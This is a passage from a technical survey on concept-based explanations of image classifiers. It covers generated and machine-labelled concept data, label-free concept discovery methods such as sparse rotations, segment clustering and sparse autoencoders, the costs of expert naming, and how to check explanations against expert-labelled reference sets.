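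The average cosine between the two directions was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1, and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. Some of the gap is probably sampling noise, since each concept had only 50 to 120 real images. But the generated images also varied too little. Their average CLIP similarity to one another was 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.74 for the real images. Directions learned from two separate sets of generated images therefore agree closely, so a good result on the split-half test described earlier does not show that generated images are representative.

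The supplement to *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* gives results for each concept. The table shows five of these concepts, with the range of results across the three generators. Importance here measures how much a concept contributes to the class score, not just whether it raises the score.

| Concept and class | Cosine with real direction | Importance, real images | Importance, generated images |
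|---|---|---|---|
| Waffled, waffle iron | 0.81–0.87 | 0.098 | 0.060–0.095 |
| Steeple, church | 0.73–0.84 | 0.111 | 0.067–0.112 |
| Striped, zebra | 0.34–0.62 | 0.195 | 0.033–0.111 |
| Spotted, Dalmatian | 0.35–0.55 | 0.171 | 0.018–0.032 |
| Cast iron, waffle iron | 0.16–0.31 | 0.130 | 0.027–0.041 |

Spots are among the most important concepts in the study when real images are used, but an analyst using generated images would conclude that they hardly matter for recognising a Dalmatian. Across all the concepts, the average difference in importance was about 0.04, which is large relative to the average importance of 0.07 with real images.

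Generating the images takes little time or money. Each concept took five to ten minutes on a consumer graphics card, and the GPT-Image-1 images cost about 150 dollars, including edited images for another test. Astolfi and colleagues leave specialised domains to future work, so their results don't cover X-rays or satellite pictures.

An analyst who generates the positive images should also generate the negatives, because both should come from the same domain. For "striped", the negatives could be the same animals without stripes.

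### The claim that a new domain needs only new components

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for doing without concept labels. It states that a new domain and task require "swapping only the backbone and concept pool". The backbone is a pretrained network with fixed weights. The concept pool comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the backbone's activations from a few active units at a time. Each unit is a candidate concept.

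AnyBottle also trains an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on the same backbone. It then builds a concept bottleneck model by adding candidates one at a time, choosing the one that best accounts for the remaining difference between the model's output and the teacher's. People do not label or list concepts at any stage.

The bottleneck did well on ordinary photographs. It matched its teacher's accuracy on most of the six image datasets, and on three of them it needed at most 27 concepts to reach 90% of its own full accuracy. For skin lesions it came within two points of the teacher, but it needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy and more than 270 to reach 98%. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and to a weak teacher. An explanation that uses hundreds of concepts would be hard to check.

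AnyBottle cannot select a concept that is missing from its pool, and Stammer and colleagues write that web-scale concept extractors rarely cover a domain's specialised concepts. Fine-tuning the pool on target images helped most on skin lesions and flowers, where the original pool fitted poorly, but fine-tuning is harder when target images are scarce. The selected concepts have no names at first. An automated agent proposes names by generating and editing test images. Stammer and colleagues advise having a person check these names and describe verifying them as an open problem.

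AnyBottle also builds a new classifier instead of explaining an existing one. An analyst with a mammogram CNN could use that network as the backbone, but the image experiments all used a CLIP-based backbone. AnyBottle may save the analyst from labelling thousands of images, but an expert in the new domain still has to decide what the concepts are.

### Where general models have seen little

Skin lesions are the only medical images in these studies, and machine-made concepts did worse on them than on birds with M-CBM but not with one version of VLG-CBM. The worst tenth of M-CBM's concepts had an average AUC of 79.1% for birds but 67.0% for skin lesions, even though GPT-4.1 supplied the test labels for both. With the version of VLG-CBM that looked for every concept in every image, the worst tenth averaged 52.9% for skin lesions and 45.6% for birds, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.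 DN-CBM, which takes its concepts from CLIP's own features, classified only 35% to 44% of the lesions correctly with about five concepts per prediction, and it explained one melanoma with the words "magnesium" and "ted".

In the correction experiment from *Measuring What Matters*, described in the first section, machine labels also fell short on more than skin lesions. CLIP's labels did worse than clinicians' on skin lesions, but the gap between machine and human labels was even wider on birds.

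None of these results measures how often machine labels agree with a dermatologist's. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* notes that this is hard to quantify on medical images without correct labels. The studies above also include no tests on X-rays, pathology slides or satellite images. They measure label accuracy directly only on birds, which appear in huge numbers of captioned photographs. A general model will probably do worse on mammograms, but the bird figures are not enough to estimate how much worse.

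Specialised vision-language models may label a domain's concepts better than general ones, because their training text contains far more of the domain's vocabulary. MONET learned from dermatology images paired with text from the medical literature, and similar models exist for pathology (CONCH) and satellite images (RemoteCLIP). However, medical captions often give the diagnosis along with the visible signs. If most captions that mention a blue-whitish veil also mention melanoma, the model's score for "blue-whitish veil" may partly measure how much a lesion looks like a melanoma. An analyst can detect this by comparing the scores with expert labels among melanomas alone.

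### Why a wrong machine label misleads

A pretrained model's labelling errors are usually systematic, and they can make a concept direction represent something other than the intended concept. Random labelling errors mostly make the direction noisier, as discussed in the section on costs.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 skin lesions are dark. A blue-whitish veil appears on 50 lesions, 40 of them dark. The labelling model cannot recognise the veil and marks every dark lesion instead. Its labels are still correct for 830 of the 1,000 images, or 83%. The analyst trains a detector on these labels, using the activations of the classifier to be explained. The detector reproduces the labels perfectly, so it also marks every dark lesion as having a veil. If the classifier gives dark lesions higher melanoma scores, the analyst will conclude that it relies on the veil, even though it may not respond to veils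 at all.

More machine labels would not reveal the mistake. Neither would a test set labelled by the same model, because this detector would have an AUC of 100% on it. Against expert labels, its AUC would be 82%, which still looks acceptable, but it would be only 50% among the dark lesions.

The InternVL3.5 experiment shows how much an explanation can depend on the labelling model. The skin lesion classifier stayed the same, but the number of distinct concepts fell from 73 to 38 because InternVL3.5 gave many of them similar, generic names that the method then merged. An analyst with the resources should label the images with two unrelated models and look closely at any concept on which the explanations differ.

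### When machine labels are good enough

To decide whether to use machine labels, the analyst needs two figures for each concept, both measured against experts on target images: the share s of images with the concept that the model marks "present", and the share f of images without it that the model wrongly marks. If the concept has a base rate of p, the share of "present" labels that are correct is

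p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The next table gives this share for two sets of error rates. The first (s = 59%, f = 20%) is the estimate for GPT-4.1 on birds, assuming half of the images showed the attribute. The second (s = 80%, f = 10%) gives 85% accuracy on a balanced set, which is within the range after allowing for mistakes in CUB's labels.

| Base rate among the labelled images | 59% found, 20% falsely marked | 80% found, 10% falsely marked |
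|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 89% |
| 20% | 42% | 67% |
| 5% | 13% | 30% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% |

The same model can produce useful labels for a common concept and almost worthless ones for a rare one. M-CBM reduces this problem by taking half of its images from those that activate the candidate concept, which should make the concept much more common than in a random sample.

A reasonable limit is that a third of the "present" labels are wrong. About as many were wrong in the CUB samples that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues checked, and detectors trained on those labels were noticeably worse but still usable. Labels with the first set of error rates would meet this limit at a base rate of 50% but not at 20%, while labels with the second set would just meet it at 20%. The error rates should also be similar across classes, for dark and light lesions, and across scanners, since large differences suggest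 that the labelling model is responding to something other than the concept. If a concept fails either test, the analyst should not train a detector on its machine labels alone.

Such labels can still help experts find examples. To collect 125 images of a concept with a base rate of 5%, an expert would have to look through about 2,500 random images. With the second set of error rates, the model would process 3,125 images and mark 422 for the expert to check, of which 125 would be correct. With the first set, it would process 4,237 and mark 930 to find the same number. At the 9 seconds per image estimated earlier, the expert's work would fall from about 6 hours to between 1 and 2.3 hours. This only helps if unlabelled images are plentiful. The model will also find only the examples it can recognise, so the expert should add some from a random sample.

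Machine labels are never good enough for the reference set, because the analyst needs that set to find the labelling model's mistakes. Experts should label it without seeing the model's labels.

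## Finding concepts without labels and naming them afterwards

Most of the methods described so far start from a list of concepts and look for a direction for each one. An analyst can instead find a set of directions from unlabelled images first and then ask an expert to name them. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas proposed a method of this kind in a 2023 paper. In its introduction, they complain about the cost of annotating each new domain.

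### A rotation that makes the detectors sparse

An image patch shows very few of the things that could appear in a picture, so if a set of directions corresponds to concepts, each position in the grid should activate only a few detectors. The method searches for directions with this property, on the assumption that they correspond to concepts.

Suppose the feature space has two dimensions, a patch has the vector (3, 3), and each detector has a threshold of 1. With the original axes as directions, both detectors fire. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The same patch now scores 4.2 on the first and 0 on the second, so only one detector fires. The rotation loses no information but describes the patch more simply.

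For the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18, the method learns 512 directions, one for each dimension. It starts from the filters themselves and adjusts the rotation over 300 passes through the data. The confidence of detector i at position p is

y_pi = σ( (w_i · x_p − b_i) / M_i )

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the margin M_i sets how gradually the confidence rises around the threshold b_i. The detector fires if y_pi is above 0.5. The method standardises the scores along each direction, so during training all detectors can share one threshold and one margin M.

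### The four losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses. The first two use each confidence divided by the sum of all confidences at the same position, q_pi = y_pi / Σ_j y_pj.

```
Sparsity:             average over p of  −Σ_i q_pi log₂ q_pi
Maximum activation:   average over p of  −Σ_i q_pi log₂ y_pi
Inactive classifier:  average over i of  max(0, ν_i − average over p of y_pi^γ) / ν_i
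Maximum margin:       1 / M
```

The sparsity loss is an entropy. It is 0 if one detector has all the confidence at a position, and highest if all detectors are equally confident. Because it depends only on relative confidence, it can be low even when no detector fires. The maximum activation loss prevents this by penalising low absolute confidence, but on its own it would allow every detector to fire everywhere. The table shows both losses for a position with three detectors, and their weighted sum, using the weights from the 2023 experiments (2 for sparsity and 5 for maximum activation).

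| Confidences | Detectors that fire | Sparsity | Maximum activation | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 2.0 |
| 0.24, 0.005, 0.005 | 0 | 0.28 | 2.28 | 12.0 |
| 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.06 | 3.5 |

These two losses still allow a useless solution in which one detector fires at every position and the other 511 never fire. The inactive classifier loss penalises any detector that covers less than a minimum share ν_i of all positions. In the simplest version, ν_i is τ/512, where τ is roughly the share of positions the detectors should cover together. With τ = 0.7, each detector should cover at least 0.14% of the positions. The exponent γ is greater than 1, so half-confident outputs count for little towards this minimum.

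The last loss keeps the margin wide. Without it, training could reduce M until σ became almost a step, which would push the detectors' outputs close to 0 or 1 without changing their directions. A tiny change in a patch could then switch a detector on or off.

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas tested the third loss by removing it. On a ResNet18 and a VGG16, the learned detectors did clearly better than the network's own filters with the loss, but had a much lower total quality than the filters without it.

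### Why the directions are at right angles

The method also keeps all directions perpendicular to one another. The 2023 paper justifies this with pairs of independent concepts, such as "car" and "red". If the directions for "car" and "red" were less than 90 degrees apart, some cars would count as red whatever their colour. If they were more than 90 degrees apart, some red cars would not count as red.

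For concepts that exclude each other, such as "car" and "tree", a wider angle might make sense. But there is hardly any room for wide angles among hundreds of directions. If n directions of length 1 have an average cosine of c between pairs, then

|w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n|² = n + n(n − 1)c ≥ 0, so c ≥ −1/(n − 1)

For 512 directions, the average cosine cannot be below −1/511, which corresponds to an angle of 90.1 degrees.

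Concepts that occur together, such as a car and its wheels, should not have perpendicular directions, and Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas acknowledge that their method does not handle this case. To support using right angles, they measured the angles between the directions that Interpretable Basis Decomposition learns from labels, and found a mean of 85.7 degrees for ResNet18 and 88.2 degrees for VGG16. This is weak evidence, because most pairs of random directions in 512 dimensions are also within 5 degrees of a right angle. The smallest angle in the ResNet18 set was 45.5 degrees, so some labelled concepts overlap strongly.

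### The comparison with labelled directions

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas needed to name their directions to compare them with labelled ones. They used Network Dissection to name each direction after the Broden label with the highest IoU on one part of the dataset, then measured that label's IoU on another part. They summarised the results in two scores.

The first score, S¹, is the number of detectors with an IoU above a threshold, integrated over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A detector with an IoU of 0.3 counts at every threshold below 0.3, so it contributes 0.3, and S¹ is the sum of all the IoUs. The second score, S², counts distinct names instead of detectors, so it is the sum of the best IoU for each name. For two "bed" detectors with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.2 and a "lamp" detector with 0.1, S¹ is 0.6 and S² is 0.4.

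Interpretable Basis Decomposition had 660 directions, one for each object or part, and the label-free method had 512. On both networks, the label-free directions had higher S¹ and lower S². The gap in S² was larger on ResNet18. According to the 2023 paper, this is because supervised learning allows one direction per concept, while the label-free method can use several directions for different appearances of the same concept. This raises S¹ but leaves fewer directions for other concepts.

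The higher S¹ means that the label-free detectors had an average IoU at least 29% higher (660/512 = 1.29). However, the comparison favored them, because each label-free detector received whichever name fitted it best, while the supervised method had to learn all 660 concepts, some from as few as ten images. On VGG16, even the network's own filters had a higher S¹ than the supervised directions, so a high S¹ is not strong evidence for the rotation.

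### Two later versions

The 2023 method uses only the distribution of the activation vectors, so a direction it finds may have little to do with the classifier's decisions. *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) adds a loss that ties the directions to those decisions. At every position, the method removes the part of the activation vector that makes a detector fire, then passes the changed vectors through the rest of the network. The loss is lowest when the classifier is as uncertain as possible between its classes. For example, if the network classifies a picture as a park because of "tree" and "bench", removing both concepts should leave no class clearly more likely than the others.

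The next table compares the two versions with each network's own filters, using all concept categories. ResNet50 classified actions in short videos, and the other two networks classified photographs.

| Network | Score | Own filters | 2023 method | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | S¹ | 35.5 | 60.9 | 69.4 |
| ResNet18 | S² | 18.3 | 28.4 | 31.5 |
| VGG16 | S¹ | 34.7 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
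| VGG16 | S² | 11.9 | 11.7 | 12.1 |
| ResNet50 | S¹ | 90.8 | 124.7 | 131.7 |
| ResNet50 | S² | 16.2 | 18.5 | 26.9 |

The new loss helped most with ResNet50, where the number of detectors named after an action rose from 140 to 1,082 and the number of distinct actions rose from 73 to 120. On VGG16, neither version found a much better range of concepts than the filters already covered.

On ResNet18, the 2023 method found no more distinct concepts than the filters did. Of its 512 directions, 423 passed the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04, and these had 201 distinct names. The 439 filters that passed also had 201 distinct names. The method's higher S² therefore came from better detectors. The 2024 version named 484 directions, with 221 distinct names.

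In 2025, Doumanoglou and colleagues dropped the requirement that directions be at right angles to one another. In a test with 448 directions on ResNet18, dropping it without a replacement lowered S² from 26.4 to 19.1, so the requirement had apparently kept the directions from duplicating one another. Adding two new losses, one that penalizes overly active detectors and one that focuses on positions where many detectors fire, raised S² to 29.0, while S¹ fell from 54.3 to 47.1.

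The 2025 paper also compares the label-free and supervised approaches more fairly, by training supervised detectors only for the names given to the label-free directions. In the table, precision is the share of a detector's marked positions that show the concept, and recall is the share of positions showing the concept that the detector marks.

| Detectors for ResNet18 | Precision | Recall | S¹ | S² |
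|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 84% | 60% | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Label-free | 81% | 20% | 50.3 | 37.0 |
| Label-free, same names merged | 73% | 35% | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| Label-free, thresholds set with labels | 60% | 43% | – | – |

The label-free method no longer leads on S¹, although it has 512 detectors for 269 names and the supervised method has one per name. When a label-free detector marks a bed, it is right almost as often as a supervised one, but it misses about four in five positions that show a bed. Merging detectors with the same name finds more of these positions, which supports the 2023 explanation that those detectors cover different appearances.

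The search for sparsity probably causes the low recall. Broden may label one position both "bed" and "bedroom". On average, 3.08 supervised detectors fire at a time, but only 1.28 label-free detectors do, so a position that counts as "bedroom" often cannot also count as "bed". An analyst can therefore use the label-free detectors to find examples of a concept, but should not conclude that the concept is absent when a detector does not fire.

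Doumanoglou and colleagues also found that directions that are easier to name tend to influence the classifier less. On ResNet18, the average effect on class predictions was 0.63 for their directions, 0.69 for the filters and 0.74 for principal components, which were much harder to name. A set of easily named directions can therefore leave out combinations of features that affect the network's predictions.

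### Does the method remove the annotation cost?

The 2023 method learns its directions without concept labels, but the experiments used labels at other steps. An analyst in a new domain would need a substitute for the labels at each of those steps.

| Step | What the experiments used | Substitute in a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the directions | Broden's images, without labels | Unlabelled target images |
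| Choosing the loss weights | Judgement in 2023, Broden's labels in 2024 | Published weights |
| Naming the directions | Broden's labels | An expert |
| Scoring the directions | Broden's labels | Expert labels for a small set of images |

The first substitution looks easy, since the classifier's own training images would do. But the 2023 experiments all used everyday photographs. The later papers used a ResNet50 that worked on video, with concept images from an extension of Broden with action labels. These results do not show that a sparse rotation of a mammogram classifier would produce directions that a radiologist recognises.

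The loss weights are a less obvious problem. In the 2024 paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues tried up to 180 settings and kept those with the highest S², which requires dense labels. They published the tuned weights for use where no labels exist. The best weight for the maximum activation loss was 2.8 on ResNet18 and 6.7 on VGG16, and the best weight for the new loss was five times as high on ResNet18 as on VGG16. The ResNet18 weights did work well on ResNet50 without further tuning, which is encouraging, but an analyst with a mammogram classifier would still need an expert to look at the directions to tell whether the published weights were good.

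### Clustering image segments

Other label-free methods start with pieces of images. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues describe how these methods developed and propose a new one.

Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), an early method, cuts the images of one class into segments of similar colour and texture. It passes each segment through the network, clusters the activations, and treats each cluster as a concept. TCAV then measures how much each concept matters for predicting the class. The main concept for zebras was black and white stripes, and for police vans it was parts of the vehicle.

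A network takes a full rectangular image as input, so ACE enlarges each segment and fills the space around it with a plain colour. The network was not trained on such images, and its response may depend partly on the fill or the changed size. ACE also discards segments and clusters that look like outliers, without measuring how much information is lost.

Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for Explainability (CRAFT) uses square patches, which need no filling but still need enlarging. It arranges their activations in a matrix A, with one row per patch, and looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

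A ≈ U V, with no negative entries in U or V

Each row of V is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in a patch. Because U and V have no negative entries, each patch is a sum of concepts, with no concept cancelling another. CRAFT then uses Sobol indices to measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each concept. According to Grobrügge and colleagues, CRAFT does not measure how much of the prediction its concepts leave unexplained.

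Doumanoglou and colleagues used the same type of factorisation as a baseline. With 384 directions on ResNet18, it had an S² of 17.4, compared with 27.5 for their own method. This does not test CRAFT, because they searched for concepts across all classes and CRAFT works on one class at a time. The factorisation also cannot be used on networks with negative activations, such as EfficientNet.

### HU-MCD

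HU-MCD (Grobrügge et al., 2025) takes its segments from the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects and parts without naming them. It keeps the finest outlines that cover at least 1% of the image. It then passes a mask through the network together with the image and, after the first layer, discards activations that come only from outside the segment, so it doesn't have to fill the surroundings with a plain colour.

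HU-MCD then clusters the activations of the segments, and sets the number of clusters to the average number of segments per image. Each cluster becomes a small subspace with several dimensions, since a concept may vary in more than one way. The method splits an activation vector φ into one part for each subspace and a remainder, so the class score splits in the same way:

w · φ = w · φ₁ + w · φ₂ + … + w · φₙ + w · φ_rest

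The remainder plays the same role as the residual in Interpretable Basis Decomposition. In the illustrative example, the concepts together account for 0.66 of the class weights. Grobrügge and colleagues report that, on ImageNet, people understood the concepts better than those of earlier methods, and the importance scores matched the network's behaviour more closely.

HU-MCD's minimum region size and its reliance on outlines could cause trouble in medical images. The minimum is 1% of the image, which is about 500 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, or a square of 22 by 22. A single calcification in a mammogram is far smaller. An analyst can lower this limit, but other signs, such as architectural distortion, have no outline to find. The 2023 rotation method does not have this problem, because it looks at every grid position whether or not it belongs to an object.

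### Sparse autoencoders

A layer can have no more perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the number of possible concepts far exceeds this limit, so a network has to store several concepts in overlapping directions. The paper explains that one can still separate the concepts if only a few are present at once.

Two dimensions can hold three concepts if only one is present at a time. For example, the concepts can have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each at 120 degrees to the others. If only the second concept is present, with a strength of 2, the vector is (−1, 1.73) and its scores along the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. Setting negative scores to zero leaves only the second concept, at its correct strength. But if the second and third concepts are both present with a strength of 1, each scores 0.5 instead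 of 1.

A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from unlabelled activations. It computes

```
h = max(0, W x + b)
x̂ = V h + c
loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i h_i
```

The first line turns the activation vector x into a longer vector h, and the second rebuilds x from it. The loss penalises poor reconstruction and, with weight λ, the total activity in h, so most entries become zero. The entries that stay active are the candidate concepts. *Position* (2025) reasons that each image contains only a few of the very many concepts a dataset may contain. The 2023 rotation method shares this idea but does not rebuild the activations.

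*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the patch activations of vision transformers, which divide an image into patches instead of using convolutions. An analyst could also train them on the grid vectors of a CNN. M-CBM uses a sparse autoencoder to find its candidate concepts.

Several studies since 2025 have used the technique on medical images. The largest of those described here, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026), used 909,873 CT and MRI images and the image vectors of two pretrained models, one biomedical and one general. The reconstruction captured up to 94.1% of the variance in the original vectors. Ten features recovered up to 87.8% of the performance on later tasks. A language model then described the features in words.

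In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) applied autoencoders to MedCLIP, a vision-language model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. By their measures, the autoencoder units were easier to interpret than MedCLIP's original features and more often responded to a single concept. They used another pretrained model, MedGemma, to name the units.

Neither the reconstruction nor the performance figure shows whether a radiologist would recognise the features. A feature that responds to one type of scanner could help to rebuild the image vector, and could also help to predict a disease that is common at the hospital using that scanner. Names from a language model need the same checks as other machine labels. Both studies also explain general-purpose models, so to explain a particular classifier, an analyst would have to train a new autoencoder on its activations.

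Someone must also choose the number of units and λ. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to pathology slides. It tried 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 units with four values of λ, and kept 2,048 units because the concepts were sparse and interpretable enough. It also warns that the training loss does not guarantee concepts that people can understand. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* finds that the usual shallow design is limited when concept directions lie close together, which could matter for similar signs such as typical and atypical pigment networks.

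| Method | What it groups | Main risk in a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 rotation method | Activations at grid positions | Concepts that occur together do not fit right angles |
| ACE | Image segments | Filling and enlarging change the network's response |
| CRAFT | Square patches | No measure of what the concepts leave out |
| HU-MCD | Segments from a pretrained model | Small signs and signs without an outline disappear |
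| Sparse autoencoder | Activations of images or patches | Many units to inspect, some without a clear meaning |

### What naming costs

These methods save effort mainly because the expert no longer has to search for examples and only names each direction from its top patches, as with single units. If naming one direction takes a minute, naming 512 takes about 8.5 hours. The time is the same whether a concept appears in half of the images or in 1 of every 200.

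The one-minute figure is an assumption, and the number of directions varies. ResNet50's last convolutional layer has 2,048 filters, and the autoencoder for pathology slides has the same number of units. The costs below use the expert rate of 100 dollars an hour from the section on labelling costs.

| Directions | Time for each | Hours for one expert | Cost with one expert | Cost with three experts |
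|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 minute | 8.5 | $853 | $2,560 |
| 512 | 3 minutes | 25.6 | $2,560 | $7,680 |
| 2,048 | 1 minute | 34.1 | $3,413 | $10,240 |
| 2,048 | 3 minutes | 102.4 | $10,240 | $30,720 |

The cost in the first row is far below the 14,958 dollars for labelling 32 concepts with expert readers, or the 113,583 dollars when one concept was rare. The cost in the last row is about twice that of labelling without a rare concept. An analyst can reduce the cost by naming only the directions that most affect the class scores, as *DeepMiner* did with single units.

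When a method finds concepts one class at a time, the naming work grows with the number of classes. ACE and CRAFT typically look for 25 concepts per class, so a classifier with three classes needs 75 names, which would take a little over an hour at a minute each. A classifier for the 365 classes of Places365 would need 9,125 names, or about 152 hours of work.

The expert also has to name the directions again whenever the classifier is retrained. At 2,560 dollars per network, naming would have cost more than the 14,958-dollar labelling project by the sixth network. A language model could produce 512 names for about 10 dollars, at the 2 cents per concept reported for M-CBM, but an expert would then have to check them.

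### Concepts that do not appear

Labels let the analyst choose the concepts, while the concepts a label-free method finds depend on the network and the images. They may not include the sign an expert considers most important. Broden contains 234 object-part concepts, but the directions the 2023 method found in ResNet18 matched only 10 of them. The network may not have encoded the others, or the search may have missed them.

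Rare signs are at a particular disadvantage. Suppose that a sign appears in 0.5% of the images and covers 2 of the 49 grid positions in each. It then fills 0.005 × 2/49 = 0.02% of all positions, but the inactive classifier loss penalises any detector that covers less than 0.14%. A detector for this sign alone is still possible, but the penalty favours one that also responds to something more common. A sign's base rate therefore affects how likely it is to get its own detector, but not how much work it takes to name that detector.

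The analyst can improve these odds by using class labels to choose which images to search. If a fifth of those images come from a class in which a quarter of the images show the sign, the sign's share rises to 0.2%, which is above the minimum. The search itself still uses no concept labels.

Some directions will have no name. Network Dissection left 89 of the 512 directions from the 2023 method unnamed, and 105 of those from the 2025 version. Some of these may represent concepts that Broden lacks but an expert could name. Others may mix several things or represent a pattern that people have no word for. The analyst should keep the unnamed directions in the explanation and report how much they contribute to the class score, because leaving them out would make the named concepts look more important than they are.

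A small unexplained remainder does not prove that the named concepts are right, because 512 independent directions in a 512-dimensional space can account for almost any vector, whatever their names. In one example from the 2025 paper, a baseball field had a class score of 19.7, and the decomposition left only 0.28 unexplained. The same explanation listed the absence of "train" among the strongest reasons for the prediction.

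If the expert notices that an important sign is missing from the list of names, the analyst can buy labels for that sign alone. Suppose 8 of the 32 signs in the earlier cost example do not appear among the directions. Three expert readers would need about 12 hours each to look for these 8 in 2,500 images, at a cost of 3,625 dollars. Paying three experts to name the 512 directions adds 2,560 dollars, for a total of 6,185 dollars. The same readers would cost 9,625 dollars to label all 32 signs. The saving disappears if more than about 20 of the 32 signs are missing.

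## Checking the explanation in the new domain

An explanation makes a claim about target images, for example that a mammogram scored high because a mass had a spiculated edge. This claim can be false whether the analyst borrowed labels, generated them with a model, or named directions found without labels. An automatic check relies on another model, which may be just as unreliable on mammograms. Somebody who can recognise a spiculated edge therefore has to label some target images. This reference set can be small because nobody trains on it.

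The claim can be wrong because the detector does not find the concept, the concept's name is wrong, or the classifier does not use the concept. Each of these errors needs its own test.

### Does the detector find the concept?

If a detector finds a share p of the n reference images that show a concept, the 95% interval for the true share is roughly

p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a detector that finds 90% of positive images, the interval is about 6 percentage points either way with 100 positive images and about 12 with 25. The formula is rough for small sets, and with 25 images it puts the upper end above 100%. The more accurate Wilson interval is about 72% to 97%.

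Even 25 positive images are enough to reject a bad detector. A detector that finds half of the examples has a 0.2% chance of finding 20 or more out of 25. Distinguishing a detector that finds 85% from one that finds 90% would probably take more than 100 positive images.

These figures assume independent images. If 100 images come from 20 patients, with five images each and a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same patient, they contain about as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 33 independent images. The interval then widens from 6 to 10 points.

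The analyst should count positives and negatives separately because overall accuracy can be misleading for a rare concept. If 1% of images show a sign, a detector that never marks the sign is 99% accurate. As with machine labels, false alarms can outnumber correct marks, and for a sign this rare, a false-alarm rate of about 1% is enough for that to happen.

The reference set therefore needs more negatives than positives. If a detector marks none of n negative images, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 3% with 100 negatives. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% takes 600 negatives. Finding most of them takes no extra work, since readers who look for 25 examples of a concept with a 5% base rate also see about 475 images without it.

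Only the concepts that appear in the explanation need checking. If there are eight, each present in at least 5% of images, a random sample of 500 images should contain about 25 or more examples of each. At the reading times given earlier, each expert would need 2.4 hours to read the sample, so three experts at 100 dollars an hour would cost about 725 dollars.

### Rare concepts and unreliable readers

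With a base rate of 0.5%, finding 25 examples takes 5,000 random images. It is tempting to have experts check only the images that the detector marks, but this cannot reveal what the detector misses. The analyst can instead sample marked and unmarked images separately and scale up the results:

```
10,000 target images: the detector marks 300

Marked:     experts label 100, and 60 show the concept
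            → about 180 of the 300
Unmarked:   experts label 200, and 1 shows the concept
            → about 49 of the 9,700

Share found:  180 / (180 + 49) = 79%
```

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single image. With one missed example found in 200 images, the true number missed could be anywhere from 1 to 267, so the detector could be finding anywhere from 40% to 99% of the examples. Most of the additional labels should therefore go to unmarked images, especially those where another model indicates the concept may be present.

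Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, refined this sampling to measure the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept it was named after. They chose images more often if both the activation and a score from SigLIP, a vision-language model, were far from average, then gave those images less weight in the calculation. This matched the precision of uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels. They settled on 90 images and two readers per unit, which cost 72 cents.

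The method is less suited to a domain that SigLIP does not cover. Sampling by activation alone did worse but still clearly beat uniform sampling. But activation sampling will rarely select the images that a detector misses.

Reader errors are a serious problem for rare concepts. In a test with clear concepts such as "lizard", the crowd workers were wrong in about 13% of their ratings. Suppose that a concept appears in 1% of images and that readers make independent errors at this rate. If two readers both mark it as present, the probability that it really is present is

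```
0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 31%
```

If half the images in the sample show the concept, the same two answers give 98%. Experts should make fewer mistakes, but the second check recommended earlier for very rare concepts applies here too.

### Is the name right?

A detector's name may be broader or narrower than what the detector responds to.

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) proposed an automatic check of a unit's proposed name. An image generator draws pictures from the name. The analyst runs these pictures and a control set of natural images through the network and records the unit's average activation on each image. Two scores then compare the groups. The AUC is here the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control image does. The other score is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, divided by the standard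 deviation of the control group's activations.

Kopf and colleagues tested the method on output units, whose correct names are the class names. For four networks trained on ImageNet, the correct names averaged AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random names averaged 0.44 to 0.49. They then applied the method to hidden units in six networks. Depending on the network, names from CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.78 to 0.95, and names from MILAN, an older captioning method, averaged 0.44 to 0.65. Some of MILAN's names, such as "white areas", are hard to draw, so the image generator may be responsible for part of MILAN's low score.

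The same weakness is more serious in a new domain. If the generator's training images included no spiculated masses, it will produce something else, the unit will not respond, and a correct name will get a low score. A wrong name could also get a high score if the generated pictures look like ordinary photographs, the control images are mammograms, and the unit responds to anything unlike a mammogram. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that generators may lack some concepts, suggest specialised generators, and leave healthcare to future work.

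An expert should look at the generated pictures before anyone relies on the score. If the expert rejects them, the analyst can replace them with the positive images in the reference set and run the other two steps unchanged.

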